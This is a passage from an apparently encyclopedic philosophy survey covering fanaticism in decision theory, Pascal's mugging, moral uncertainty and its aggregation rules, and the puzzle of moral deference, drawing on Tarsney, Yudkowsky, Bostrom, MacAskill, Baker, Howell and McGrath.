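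The remaining assumption is acyclicity, which Tarsney considers the easiest of the three to reject, though rejecting it still has serious drawbacks. Someone who keeps all three assumptions can't always prefer a certain improvement to a shift in probability, however large the improvement and however small the shift. This falls well short of fanaticism, since it is also true of people with bounded utility.

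### Quantile discounting

Quantile discounting is a rule for people who would rather accept preference cycles. A quantile discounter lists each option's possible results from worst to best and compares the options percentile by percentile, comparing median with median, for instance. If one option is better everywhere except in a range narrower than her threshold, she chooses it, however much worse it is in that range. When humanity has a 50% chance of a vast future, funding the charity is better by a thousand lives at every percentile except in a range 10⁻¹⁸ wide, where the research turns extinction into utopia. She ignores that range and funds the charity, and she would do the same at any other level of background risk.

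Because she sorts the results first, she is indifferent among the four arrangements of 4, 3, 2 and 1. But her preferences still form the cycle in the table if her threshold is just over 25%, because after sorting, each row is better than the one above it in three quarters of the range.

With a realistic threshold, the cycle would be very long. Someone who ignores differences below one in 10¹⁵ need not have any cycle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps. At one trade a second, completing it would take about 32 million years, and to exploit her a dealer would have to convince her that she faced a series of choices that long. The rule is therefore fairly safe in practice, but the preferences are still incoherent. The protection also shrinks as the threshold rises, and a threshold of just over 1% allows a cycle of a hundred steps.

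### Constrained permissivism

Tarsney thinks fanaticism and general anti-fanaticism both go too far, and defends a position between them called constrained permissivism. It forbids fanatical preferences because of the money pump with the blue and green coins, and general anti-fanaticism because of the preference cycles. It permits a person to maximise expected utility with any bounded utility function that gives better outcomes more utility, or to have incomplete preferences, which are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

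Preferences are incomplete when someone neither prefers one option to another nor finds them equally good. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) describes Patricia, who is deciding whether to become an artist or a banker. Neither life seems better to her, but they aren't equal either, because an extra $1,000 in salary wouldn't settle the matter. A donor could feel the same way about saving a thousand people and taking a slim chance of utopia, and she might still have no preference if she could save 1,001.

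The usual objection is that such a person can drift into a loss. Suppose Patricia has an offer to work as an artist for $50,000. She gives it up for a job at a bank, then gives that up for an artist's job at $49,000. Neither exchange went against her preferences, but she has lost $1,000. Unlike the academic's preferences, however, hers allowed the loss without requiring it.

Tarsney's solution is that a rational person doesn't plan to do anything that would leave her with a dominated prospect. Patricia may switch to banking, but if she does, she must intend to refuse the worse-paid artist's job. Tarsney treats preferences as intentions about choices a person might face, so turning down the first job gives her a preference she didn't have before. She could still change her mind later and end up with $49,000, but someone with complete preferences could also lose money by changing her mind.

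This resembles resolute choice, which Tarsney rejects as a defence of fanaticism. But the resolute fanatic has to stick to her plan when she would prefer to abandon it, whereas Patricia doesn't act against any preference when she refuses the worse-paid job. She had no preference between banking and that job until her earlier choice gave her one.

Someone with incomplete preferences can behave like a general anti-fanatic for a long time. If offered the four steps for a small fee each, she could take the first three. She must refuse the fourth, because it would return her to the starting point after paying four fees. With a threshold of one in 10¹⁵, she could prefer the sure improvement nearly 10¹⁵ times before she had to stop. Tarsney grants that going this far might be unreasonable but doesn't think it is obviously irrational.

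She could also come very close to fanaticism. Her utility could be bounded but rise in proportion to the number of lives until that number is too large to write out. Or she could follow expected value in every ordinary choice and leave open where she would stop. Either way, she can't plan to trade every possible result of a St. Petersburg game for another turn. She can get closer to fanaticism than to its opposite because expected value can rank any finite list of prospects without contradiction, whereas general anti-fanaticism already produces a contradiction with four rows of a table.

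### Objections to incomplete preferences

Tarsney and colleagues themselves raise an objection to the idea that two lives can be neither better, worse nor equal. Suppose a coin toss will decide the careers of two people like Patricia:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | The first is an artist, the second a banker | The first is a banker, the second an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both are slightly better-paid artists | Both are bankers |

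Each person has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, but an artist earns a little more in Lottery 2. Lottery 2 is therefore better for each person, and so apparently better overall. But if the two careers are incomparable, no possible result of Lottery 2 is better than any possible result of Lottery 1, so it is hard to see how Lottery 2 could be better.

*Share the Sugar* suggests that people who believe in incomparable lives should reject this last thought, which the paper calls Negative Dominance. Lederman shows that, when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, Negative Dominance also conflicts with independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Anyone who accepts independence therefore has another reason to reject Negative Dominance. But Lederman also develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and abandons independence.

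Caspar Hare's related puzzle concerns a single person. Suppose a coin toss has determined which of two envelopes contains Patricia's contract as an artist and which her contract as a banker, and someone has added a dollar to the left one. The left envelope gives her the same chances plus a dollar, so stochastic dominance requires her to take it. Yet whichever contract it contains, she won't prefer that contract plus the dollar to the contract on the right. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that she must still take the left envelope. Tarsney needs this verdict to hold in general, because the permissive view relies on stochastic dominance to rule out bad gambles.

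Both puzzles concern incomparable outcomes, whereas Tarsney's argument about fanaticism assumes that any two outcomes are comparable and allows incomparability only between uncertain prospects. But *Share the Sugar* also argues that if all outcomes are comparable, a large class of lotteries must be comparable too. It relies on a principle about each person's separate chances, similar to Anteriority. The paper calls this principle attractive, but Tarsney rejects principles of this kind in the later case against fanaticism. A reader convinced by Anteriority therefore has a reason to doubt the permissive view as well as a reason to accept fanaticism.

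A simpler worry is that permissivism permits too much. Many people think it would be irrational, not just unusual, to give up a sure utopia for a one-in-a-googol chance of something better, but on Tarsney's view this can be rational. The view also seems to give donors little guidance about where to send their money.

### Doubt about the rest of the world

Stochastic dominance alone seems to give very little of that guidance. It doesn't even require someone to prefer a 50% chance of saving a thousand people to a 51% chance of saving ten. But Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, shows that it requires much more of people who care about the total amount of good in the world and don't know how much there is already. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty, meaning doubt about things of value that the choice can't affect. Wilkinson used the same effect against anti-fanatics in the Egyptology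 argument.

A gamble might have an even chance of saving two people or causing one death. Considered alone, it doesn't dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing is sure to avoid the death. But the total value of the outcome also includes everything else of value in the world, which we can measure in lives. For any given total, the gamble can help to reach it if the rest of the world falls short by up to two lives, and can prevent it from being reached if the rest of the world reaches it with less than one life to spare.

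Suppose each one-life range around that total has a probability of about 0.1%. The gamble then has a 1/2 × 0.2% = 0.1% chance of turning a failure into a success and a 1/2 × 0.1% = 0.05% chance of turning a success into a failure, so it makes reaching the total more likely. If her uncertainty is spread smoothly enough, the same is true of every total, so the gamble dominates.

This doesn't take much uncertainty. In one of Tarsney's examples, someone is 95% confident that she knows the value of the rest of the world to within 500 lives either way. She can do nothing or take a gamble with a 50% chance of causing one death and some smaller chance of saving two people. The gamble has the higher expected value if the chance of saving them is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%, so dominance and expected value disagree only between those two figures.

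For very small probabilities, the effect runs out. A long shot can't raise the chance of reaching any total by more than its own probability of success. Saving one person for certain also makes every total more likely, by the probability that the world would otherwise have fallen just short of it. If that exceeds the long shot's probability for even one total, the long shot doesn't dominate, no matter how large the prize. As a rough rule, a long shot with a large enough prize dominates when its probability is greater than

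lives saved for certain ÷ spread of the background

where the spread is the width of the range that contains the middle half of her estimates.

### When anti-fanatics have to follow expected value

The spread is probably enormous for anyone who counts all lives. Nobody knows exactly how many humans and other animals have ever lived, or whether most animals' lives have been good or bad. Tarsney puts this uncertainty at billions of human lives at least, and much higher if an average vertebrate counts for even a ten-thousandth of a human. Choices such as whether to vote then plausibly fall well within the range where dominance and expected value agree.

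The comparison is closer for extinction risk. In 2025 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that its most cost-effective programme saved a life for about $3,500. Suppose the spread of the background is 10¹⁴ lives. Spending the $3,500 on reducing extinction risk would then dominate saving one person only if it had more than about a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of securing a vast future.

One estimate of that chance starts from a forecast of a 1% risk of extinction this century and assumes that a tenth of it comes from biotechnology. The researchers Millett and Snyder-Beattie judged in 2017 that $250 billion could cut the biotechnology risk by at least 1% of its level. Benjamin Todd was more hopeful and thought that $100 billion could reduce the total risk by a whole percentage point. The last column below assumes that humanity, if it survives the century, has a 1 in 100 chance of fulfilling most of its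 potential:

| Basis for the estimate | Cut in extinction risk from $3,500 | Chance of securing a vast future |
|---|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Todd | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² |

The first estimate is below the threshold and the second is well above it. But a donor who gave Todd's figure only a 1% chance of being right would still put the chance at 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ or more, which is above the threshold. Tarsney therefore thinks reducing extinction risk very probably dominates. If so, people with bounded utility and tail discounters should choose it too, since both accept stochastic dominance.

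This striking result rests on guesses about the cost of reducing risk, and it holds only under three further conditions. The value of the world must be a sum in which every life counts equally, wherever and whenever it is lived. Extreme possibilities must be probable enough. Finally, the background must be statistically unrelated to what the options achieve, which is doubtful when the same unknown fact affects both, as the correct theory of physics did in Tarsney's spacecraft example. The argument does not apply to someone who uses Barrett's difference-making rule, but that person must give up stochastic dominance.

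Even when the conditions hold, anti-fanatics and permissivists can depart from expected value maximisation if the chances are small enough. At any moment, a person might be carrying a new and deadly germ without symptoms, and humanity's survival might depend on whether she passes it on. If the future could contain enough lives, maximising expected value might require her to avoid restaurants and concerts for good and to wear full protective equipment to work. Tarsney thinks that the reduction in risk is probably too small, compared with what she would give up, for these precautions to dominate living normally. If it is too small, dominance does not require the precautions, however many future lives are at stake, and she may live normally.

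## Huge stakes on a stranger's word or in a doubted moral theory

Most of the examples so far gave the size of the prize and its probability. In real life somebody has to supply those figures, and that person may not be credible. An expected value calculation can then let a person who is almost certainly lying decide what someone else does. A moral theory that is almost certainly false can have the same effect.

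### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, described a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of people if he doesn't get it. Bostrom (2009), in a dialogue also called *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with a promise. A mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks Pascal to hand over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, in return for ten times that amount tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would keep the promise, and refuses. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal thinks he is much less likely to bring 20,000 livres than 100, and refuses again.

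The mugger now says that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can grant any amount of happiness. Pascal's credence that this is true, and that the man would also keep any promise he made, however generous, is 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Pascal values every happy day equally, without limit, and the money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10¹⁸. The expected gain is

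10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

and Pascal hands over his wallet.

If he made a mistake, it was settling on a single credence, before he heard the number, for every promise the man might make. The table assumes that 100 livres are worth ten happy days. Its last two columns show what would have happened if his credence had kept falling in proportion as the promise grew.

| Happy days promised | Pascal's credence | Expected days | Credence falling in proportion | Expected days |
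|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 0.01 | 10⁻³ | 0.01 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 100 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.01 |
| 10²⁴ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 100 million | 10⁻²⁶ | 0.01 |

Between the first row and the third, Pascal's credence fell by a factor of 10¹³, but the promise grew by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the offer became ten thousand times as attractive. Pascal would also be vulnerable if his credence kept falling, but more slowly than the promise grew. If it fell tenfold whenever the promise grew a hundredfold, each such increase would make the offer ten times as attractive. The mugger picks the number, so he could control Pascal's choice by adding zeros.

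The usual standards for trusting testimony don't protect Pascal, because they are standards for when to believe a speaker, and he already doesn't believe the mugger. He has even followed Hume's advice to proportion belief to the evidence. But the expected-value calculation needs only a credence above zero, and the mugger points out that his word must count at least a little in favour of what he says.

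### Making belief fall with the promise

Yudkowsky's original worry was that a respectable method of assigning credences doesn't make them fall fast enough as the promised stakes grow. The method halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit (binary digit) needed to state it in full. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky grants that this could deal with a promise to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, because a full description of the mugger's world would probably take more than 332 bits, giving it a probability below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But a promise to save a googolplex of lives, or 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, takes hardly any longer to state. Yudkowsky also thinks Bostrom's 10¹⁸ days are far too few to cause trouble, since he would give a random stranger less than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of having such powers.

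The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why credence in a promise should fall in proportion to the size of the promise. If the fate of N people depends on one decision, only a few people can be in a position to make it. Someone who doesn't know which person she is should therefore start with a probability of roughly 1 in N that she is one of those few. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

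The leverage penalty cancels out the number of lives, so only the evidence matters. Suppose the mugger produces evidence that is a million times likelier if he is telling the truth than if he is lying. In *Some really fast comments on the Pascal's Mugging part*, Yudkowsky works out that the listener should then act as if a million lives were at stake, whatever number the mugger named. The penalty must also be large enough to justify refusing the mugger. If her credence in a promise to save N lives is exactly 1/N, the promise is worth one life in expectation, and she should still pay him five dollars. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the penalty for complexity.

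The drawback is that some truths become impossible to believe. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger tears open the sky and shows his listener the button that will save a googolplex people. She still refuses to believe him, because she would need about 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence and her eyes supply about a million a second. Days later a colleague finds simple equations that fit every observation of dark energy, and she has to reject them too, because they imply that people alive today could affect a googolplex descendants.

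She could at least pay the mugger once the sky has opened. If that sight is a billion times more likely when he is telling the truth than when he is lying, her five dollars saves a billion lives in expectation, although she remains practically certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning suspicious. If he actually saw such evidence, he would rather admit that his original probability must have been wrong. He would not pay a mugger who merely asked him to imagine it.

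These difficulties arise only with absurdly large numbers. Yudkowsky estimates that the hundred billion humans who have ever lived may decide the fate of 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life. Under the penalty, the prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10⁻⁶⁸, but 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome that, and a person can get that much by looking around the room.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the objection that such penalties are motivated reasoning. According to this objection, people should form beliefs from evidence and then decide what to do, but here they seem to adopt a belief because they dislike the consequences of not holding it. Holden Karnofsky defends a similar scepticism from experience, on the grounds that hardly any of a person's past actions have had enormous effects, but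 this reasoning could make people too sceptical about rare events. The post compares the penalty to the preference for simple explanations, which people need in order to learn even though nobody can prove it correct. Hanson's argument seems a better answer to the objection, because it would apply even if no mugger had ever asked for money.

### Opposite possibilities, ceilings and motives

Some readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that paying the mugger might as easily kill people as save them, so the possibilities cancel. Pascal's critics said the same about his wager. The objection is weak in both cases because even a tiny imbalance between the possibilities matters. With 10¹⁸ happy days on offer, paying is worth giving up a day's happiness if it raises the chance of getting them by just over 10⁻¹⁸. One commenter gave a reason to expect an imbalance, noting that people keep their word "more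 often than dictated by chance".

Hiller and Hasan (2025), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, offer a subtler version, arguing that Pascal may discount the mugger's reward if refusing could bring him many other rewards of the same kind, which he hasn't thought of because nobody has mentioned them. This corrects a bias, since the mugger's offer is only one of countless bizarre possibilities. But Pascal still has to assume that the mugger's promise adds nothing to the chance of this particular reward.

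A ceiling on utility works more reliably. Suppose Pascal's utility for n happy days is n/(n + 1,000,000,000). One day then has a utility of about 10⁻⁹. At a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, no promise can have an expected utility above 10⁻¹⁶, so he keeps his wallet. If the sky opened and his credence rose to a half, he would pay, as he should. But if his utility rose much more slowly towards the ceiling, he would still pay the mugger, just as Barrett's donor would fund the research.

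The mugger's motives are also evidence. He wants the wallet, he began by threatening to shoot Pascal though he had no gun, and he can easily add zeros to his offer. A bigger number should make Pascal more suspicious, though it isn't obvious that his suspicion should grow as fast as the number. Another commenter argued that anyone who takes such threats seriously lets every stranger control her with unfounded assertions, and that others will find out. This is a good reason to have a policy of refusing. But if Pascal has no limit on utility, the mugger can claim to offer more than Pascal could ever gain from the policy.

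Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his expected utilities. Pascal is far more likely to have misjudged a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ than the mugger is to be honest. But he could have set it too low as easily as too high, so the possibility of error isn't by itself a reason to keep the wallet.

Distrusting the speaker doesn't help a listener resist an argument she can check for herself. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that everyday actions affect it, rather than claiming magic powers. His motives are as selfish as the first mugger's, but his argument doesn't depend on trusting him.

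### When the unlikely warning is true

Ignoring every chance below some threshold would rule out the mugger's claim, but also some true warnings. Suppose an anonymous caller tells an official that a dam will burst tonight and drown a town of 100,000 people. She gets many hoax calls, and her credence in this one is 1 in 200,000. Under Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768, she should ignore it. But the expected loss is half a life, which is ample reason to send an engineer to look. If her credence is reasonable, about one such call in 200,000 will be true. An official who always ignores them will eventually lose a town, and under the threshold she should ignore them even if the town has ten million people.

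Someone with the utility function n/(n + 1,000,000,000) would still value the call at almost exactly half a life. A leverage penalty would let her believe the warning once the engineer had found a crack. Both approaches do better than the threshold here because they allow for checking. Checking is usually the sensible response to an alarming claim from a stranger, although the mugger in Bostrom's story offers nothing to check until it is too late.

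Some alarming claims aren't improbable. Yudkowsky complains that people now use the name of his thought experiment, "Pascal's mugging", for any appeal with high stakes, even when nobody has shown that the probability is low.

### Uncertainty about morality

People can know all the relevant facts and still be unsure what they ought to do. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do, but she doesn't know how strong her duties to distant strangers are.

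Their main proposal for such cases is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if a given moral theory is true. Its expected choiceworthiness is its average choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by one's credence in each.

The rule is attractive because its verdicts depend on how much is at stake as well as on which theory is more likely. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives the example of a lie to avoid a trivial social awkwardness. Someone has a credence of 2/3 in utilitarianism, on which lying is slightly better (lying scores 2 and telling the truth 1), and 1/3 in Kant's ethics, on which lying is seriously wrong (lying scores −100 and telling the truth 10). Telling the truth has an expected score of 4 and lying −32, so under the rule she should tell the truth, even though she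 thinks lying is more likely to be right.

With higher stakes, the same arithmetic gives control to theories that she hardly believes. Suppose she is 99% confident in a theory on which an act scores +10 and gives 1% to one on which it scores −10,000. Doing nothing scores 0 on both. The act's expected choiceworthiness is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10,000) = 9.9 − 100 = −90.1

so she must not do it. The verdict changes only when her credence in the second theory drops below about 1 in 1,000. If the act scored −10 million on that theory, a credence of one in a million would be enough to forbid it.

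Some moral theories may treat certain acts as infinitely wrong. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure that he should, but has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is never permissible. If absolutism gives lying a score of minus infinity, then under their rule he must let the ten people die, however small his credence in absolutism. If he also has any credence in a theory on which failing to save them is infinitely wrong, neither option has a defined score better than the other's. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this "simply breaks" their rule.

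Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, considered either accepting the result or giving such theories at most an infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both options. They think it would be overconfident to dismiss absolutism so completely, given the testimony of philosophers such as Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe.

### Borrowing a solution from decision theory

Their main reply is that fanaticism also arises under uncertainty about facts, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker doubts this because the solutions may depend on the questions the person is unsure about.

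Someone unsure which moral theory is true can't simply adopt a bounded utility function, because moral theories disagree about whether value has a limit. On total utilitarianism, for example, each additional happy life adds as much value as the one before. If she has any credence in an unbounded theory, that theory can still dominate her decision.

She could instead leave the scores alone and be cautious about moral risk, using a utility function with a ceiling of 100 and a floor of −100. On the function Baker uses as an illustration, a score of 10 has a utility of 9.97 and a score of −10,000 has a utility of almost exactly −100. The act now has an expected utility of about 8.9, and she may do it. But the function also gives very different large scores almost the same utility. Suppose one option scores 100,000 on a theory in which she has 49% credence, another scores 10,000 on a theory in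 which she has 51% credence, and each scores nothing on the other theory. Both high scores have a utility of about 100, so she must choose the second option, although ten times as much is at stake on the first theory.

Baker also asks what she should do if she isn't sure that such caution is appropriate. If she gives some credence to maximising expected choiceworthiness without a ceiling, the stakes will look far higher on that rule, and the same problem arises when she chooses between decision rules. She could hold that people should follow the correct decision theory, whether or not they know which it is. Baker leaves this option open, but it fits poorly with the idea that uncertainty about morality should affect what she does.

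Ignoring possibilities that she knows to be false has another weakness. Baker grants that she may know the mugger is a fraud, but she doesn't know that absolutism is false or that longtermism is false. Longtermism is roughly the view that many present choices matter enormously because they will affect a vast number of people in the future.

MacAskill and colleagues also give a reply that does depend on moral uncertainty. Doug's calculation assumed that utilitarianism and absolutism agree about the value of saving a life. If they agree instead about how bad a lie is, saving ten lives is vastly more important according to utilitarianism than avoiding the lie is according to absolutism. MacAskill and colleagues find this comparison less plausible, but a small credence in it is enough to let Doug lie. The reply gives the right answer in a worrying way, because the decision again depends on an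 unlikely view with enormous stakes.

### Equal say, trimming and a parliament

Statistical normalisation rescales the scores so that every theory has the same spread across the available options. She then weights the rescaled scores by credence, as before. For the 99% and 1% theories, the gap between acting and doing nothing becomes the same size on both, so acting gets a much higher total score.

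Baker objects that this removes the sensitivity to stakes that made the original rule attractive. Someone might divide her credence equally between Dudeism, a mock religion which teaches that people should take it easy, and Peter Singer's view that affluent people must give up a great deal to relieve suffering. After normalisation, Dudeism would have as much influence on how she spends her money as Singer's view. The scores still measure how much better one option is than another within each theory, but no longer whether the whole decision is grave or trivial.

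Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, keep the original scores but trim the extremes, much as a tail discounter does with outcomes. For each option, they drop the theories with the lowest and highest scores, up to a fixed share of the credence at each end, such as 10%, and compare the weighted averages of the rest. Trimming as much as possible leaves the median, the score with at most half the credence on either side. Szabo and colleagues prove that under maximising expected choiceworthiness, theories can always determine the ranking of the options, however little credence they have. A trimmed average prevents this when the theories' total credence is within the trimmed share, and the median prevents it when their total is below 50%.

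A second case shows the drawback. Suppose she is 51% confident that an act is slightly good (+1) and 49% confident that it is an atrocity (−10,000). Nearly everyone would say she shouldn't risk it.

| Rule | 99% for +10, 1% for −10,000 | 51% for +1, 49% for −10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Refrain | Refrain |
| Utility with a ceiling and floor | Act | Refrain |
| Normalisation | Act | Act |
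| Average after trimming 10% | Act | Refrain |
| Median | Act | Act |

Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that the median permits the atrocity, because a theory with more than half the credence determines the verdict. My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever theory she finds most likely, also permits it. They suspect that moderate trimming is the best compromise. It gives sensible answers in both cases, but its threshold is arbitrary, as any threshold would be. In the first case, a credence of 10% in the forbidding theory would have no effect on the act's score, while 10.1% would bring the score to about −1,000.

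Toby Newberry and Toby Ord propose a more flexible arrangement, an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates debate and bargain over what to do. In the second case, the 49 delegates who regard the act as an atrocity could offer concessions on other matters to the 51 who think it slightly good, and would need to persuade only two of them. In the first case, a lone delegate would have to win over fifty others with one vote to trade. High stakes can therefore affect the outcome, but a theory's credence limits how much. It is hard to work out what such a parliament would decide, because that depends on the rules of bargaining and on what else is up for decision.

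### How persons differ from theories

The mugger and the 1% theory gain control in the same way, because each is weighted by its credence multiplied by its claimed stakes. By this rule, if two equally implausible strangers ask Pascal for his wallet, he should give it to the one who promises more. MacAskill and colleagues allow the same to happen with theories, since they hold that for any theory there is another with the same verdicts but with every score multiplied by a million, or by any other number. Someone with equal credence in both versions will act almost entirely on the one with the larger scores.

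But suspicion of the speaker, the most natural reply to the mugger, has little force against a moral theory. The mugger can ask Pascal for his credence, choose a number large enough to outweigh Pascal's doubt, and come back tomorrow if the trick works. Nobody invents absolutism to take Doug's money, and Doug won't face more such theories because he acts on it.

Evidence also bears differently on the mugger's story and on an amplified moral theory. The mugger can support his story by opening the sky or undermine it by failing to turn up with the reward, and lying explains his behaviour much better than his story does. Baker points out that a theory and its amplified version give the same verdicts for the same reasons, so judgements about particular cases can't favour one over the other, and neither is simpler. Hanson's reason for a leverage penalty is that few people can be in a position to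 decide the fate of a googolplex others. This doesn't carry over to moral theories, because if lying is infinitely wrong, everyone who can speak can do something infinitely wrong.

The theory is easier to resist than the mugger in one respect. The mugger promises happy days, which Pascal already values, whereas absolutism and utilitarianism share no agreed unit. Someone can deny that the two theories' scores are comparable, and then the calculation can't begin. But she would also lose the reason for telling the truth in Baker's example of the trivial lie, because that reason depended on comparing how much was at stake on each theory.

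People usually learn of moral theories from others who believe them, and those advocates can have motives even though the theories themselves don't. A fundraiser can choose whichever theory makes her cause look most important, and listeners who can't assess the theory themselves may give it some credence because she, or someone they admire, accepts it.

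## What moral deference is, and why it seems odd

A listener can give a theory some credence because someone she admires accepts it, and still weigh that person's opinion against her own. People often go further and adopt the other person's view. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, defines deference more precisely as forming and sustaining a belief because someone else believes it.

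Both parts of the definition matter. Suppose a woman asks a friend whether she should tell her sister that the sister's husband is gambling, and the friend says yes. If the friend points out that the sister is about to buy a house with him, and the woman sees that this settles the matter, she has taken advice, because the friend's word started her belief but no longer sustains it. If she believes she should tell her sister only because her friend thinks so, she has deferred. Now suppose the friend later admits that she answered without thinking. The woman has lost her only reason for the belief if she deferred, but not if she saw the point about the house.

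Persuasion, like deference, leaves people with moral beliefs they owe to someone else, but Matheson (2017), in *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*, notes that there is nothing wrong with persuasion. Obeying a rule or an order differs from deference because it requires no belief. A soldier can carry out an order he thinks is wrong, and a visitor can take off her shoes in a temple without believing that wearing them would be wrong. Howell makes a similar distinction between acting on someone's judgement and believing it. He might always wear the shirt his wife recommends without forming any opinion about whether it looks best.

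Deference doesn't require the other person to say anything. Howell imagines a future brain scanner that reveals what someone really thinks about a moral question. Adopting that belief because of the scan would still be deference, and it would still seem strange, even though the person had no chance to lie.

### Pure and impure deference

In many apparent cases of moral deference, a person relies on someone else only for facts. Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, describe John, who thinks he should give to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar. He asks Stephanie, who works for a non-profit, which charity that is, and gives to the one she names. In another case, John slaps a colleague for interpreting his question uncharitably at a seminar. His only defence is that Stephanie told him slapping was permissible in that situation.

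Nobody minds John's reliance on Stephanie about the charity, because he supplies the moral principle and she supplies the fact. This is impure deference. His deference about the slap is pure if Stephanie knew nothing relevant about the incident that he didn't. The philosopher Sarah McGrath drew this distinction in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). Deference is also impure if the other person is just in a better state to think. For example, John has to grade an essay by a student who has disrupted his class all term, and he worries that his irritation will make him too harsh. He asks Stephanie what grade it deserves because she is calmer, not because she is a moral expert.

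Whether moral testimony is pure depends partly on how the listener uses it. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony: Once More With Feeling*, gives the example of two people who both think that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain. One, an expert on animal pain, says that eating fish is wrong. The other can infer that fish feel pain and then draw the moral conclusion herself, in which case she has used a purely moral statement as evidence about fish. This probably happens often, because people usually know roughly what their friends and relatives care about. In Fletcher's purer example, someone mentions that her cousin did something immoral at the weekend but is cut off before she can explain. A listener who knows nothing about the cousin, and still believes that he did something wrong, is relying on the speaker's word alone.

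Howell also distinguishes cases by whose values determine the answer. A man whose parents want to know if they were good parents might ask his priest whether to lie to them. He already thinks he should be honest and honour his parents, and he wants help weighing the two. The priest works as a kind of calculator for the man's own values. Howell finds it more troubling if the man doesn't know which of his values produced the answer, and worse still if he asks the priest what to value in the first place.

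### Google Morals and McGrath's puzzle

Howell relies on Google Maps to find his way around New York and sees nothing wrong with that. He imagines an app called Google Morals, which gives correct answers to moral questions. Its users could find out whether the pleasure of a steak justifies the animal's suffering, or whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people. Howell thinks something would be wrong with relying on this app, even though he assumes for the sake of argument that moral questions have objective answers and that the app knows them.

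McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, turns this feeling into a challenge to moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Davia and Palmira set out the argument as follows:

1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not seem suspicious.
3. Deferring to them does seem suspicious.

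McGrath discusses an argument against moral realism that compares morality with other subjects. If Luc doesn't know where Tartu is, he can ask someone who knows geography and believe her when she says it is in Estonia. If some moral facts are hard to discover, we would expect some people to be better than others at discovering them. Relying on those people should then be, in McGrath's words, "no more peculiar than deference about scientific matters or geography". But it does seem more peculiar, so, according to the argument, moral realism is false. McGrath doesn't claim to have refuted realism, and favours one of the realist replies, but wants to show how hard the puzzle is.

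Deference also seems odd on some non-moral questions. Matheson finds it acceptable to defer about etiquette, logic or which legal defence to use, but odd to defer about whether God exists or whether people have free will. Controversy can't fully explain the oddness. Hardly anyone disputes that torturing babies is wrong, yet Davia and Palmira think others would react with incredulity to a person who believed it only on someone else's word. Hills (2013), in a survey of the debate, states the puzzle without comparing morality with other subjects: if a person would gain moral knowledge by trusting someone, how could doing so be a mistake?

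### Children, emergencies and people who know they are biased

A four-year-old who believes that biting her brother is wrong because her father says so is deferring, and nobody thinks less of her for it. Howell says that young children have to defer to become moral agents, though he suspects that parents teach more by encouraging and discouraging behaviour than by telling children what is right. Once the girl holds the belief because she sees that biting hurts her brother, she is no longer deferring, even though the belief came from her father. If at thirty she still believed it only because he said so, something would have gone wrong. So whether deference seems odd depends on what we can expect of the person.

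Howell also thinks that ordinary adults should defer in emergencies. Suppose people in a crowded lifeboat have seconds to decide whether to turn back for one more swimmer, at some risk to everyone aboard. A passenger too frightened to think may reasonably take the captain's word that they ought to go back. She could instead help to row without deciding whether he is right. She would then be acting on his judgement without adopting his belief.

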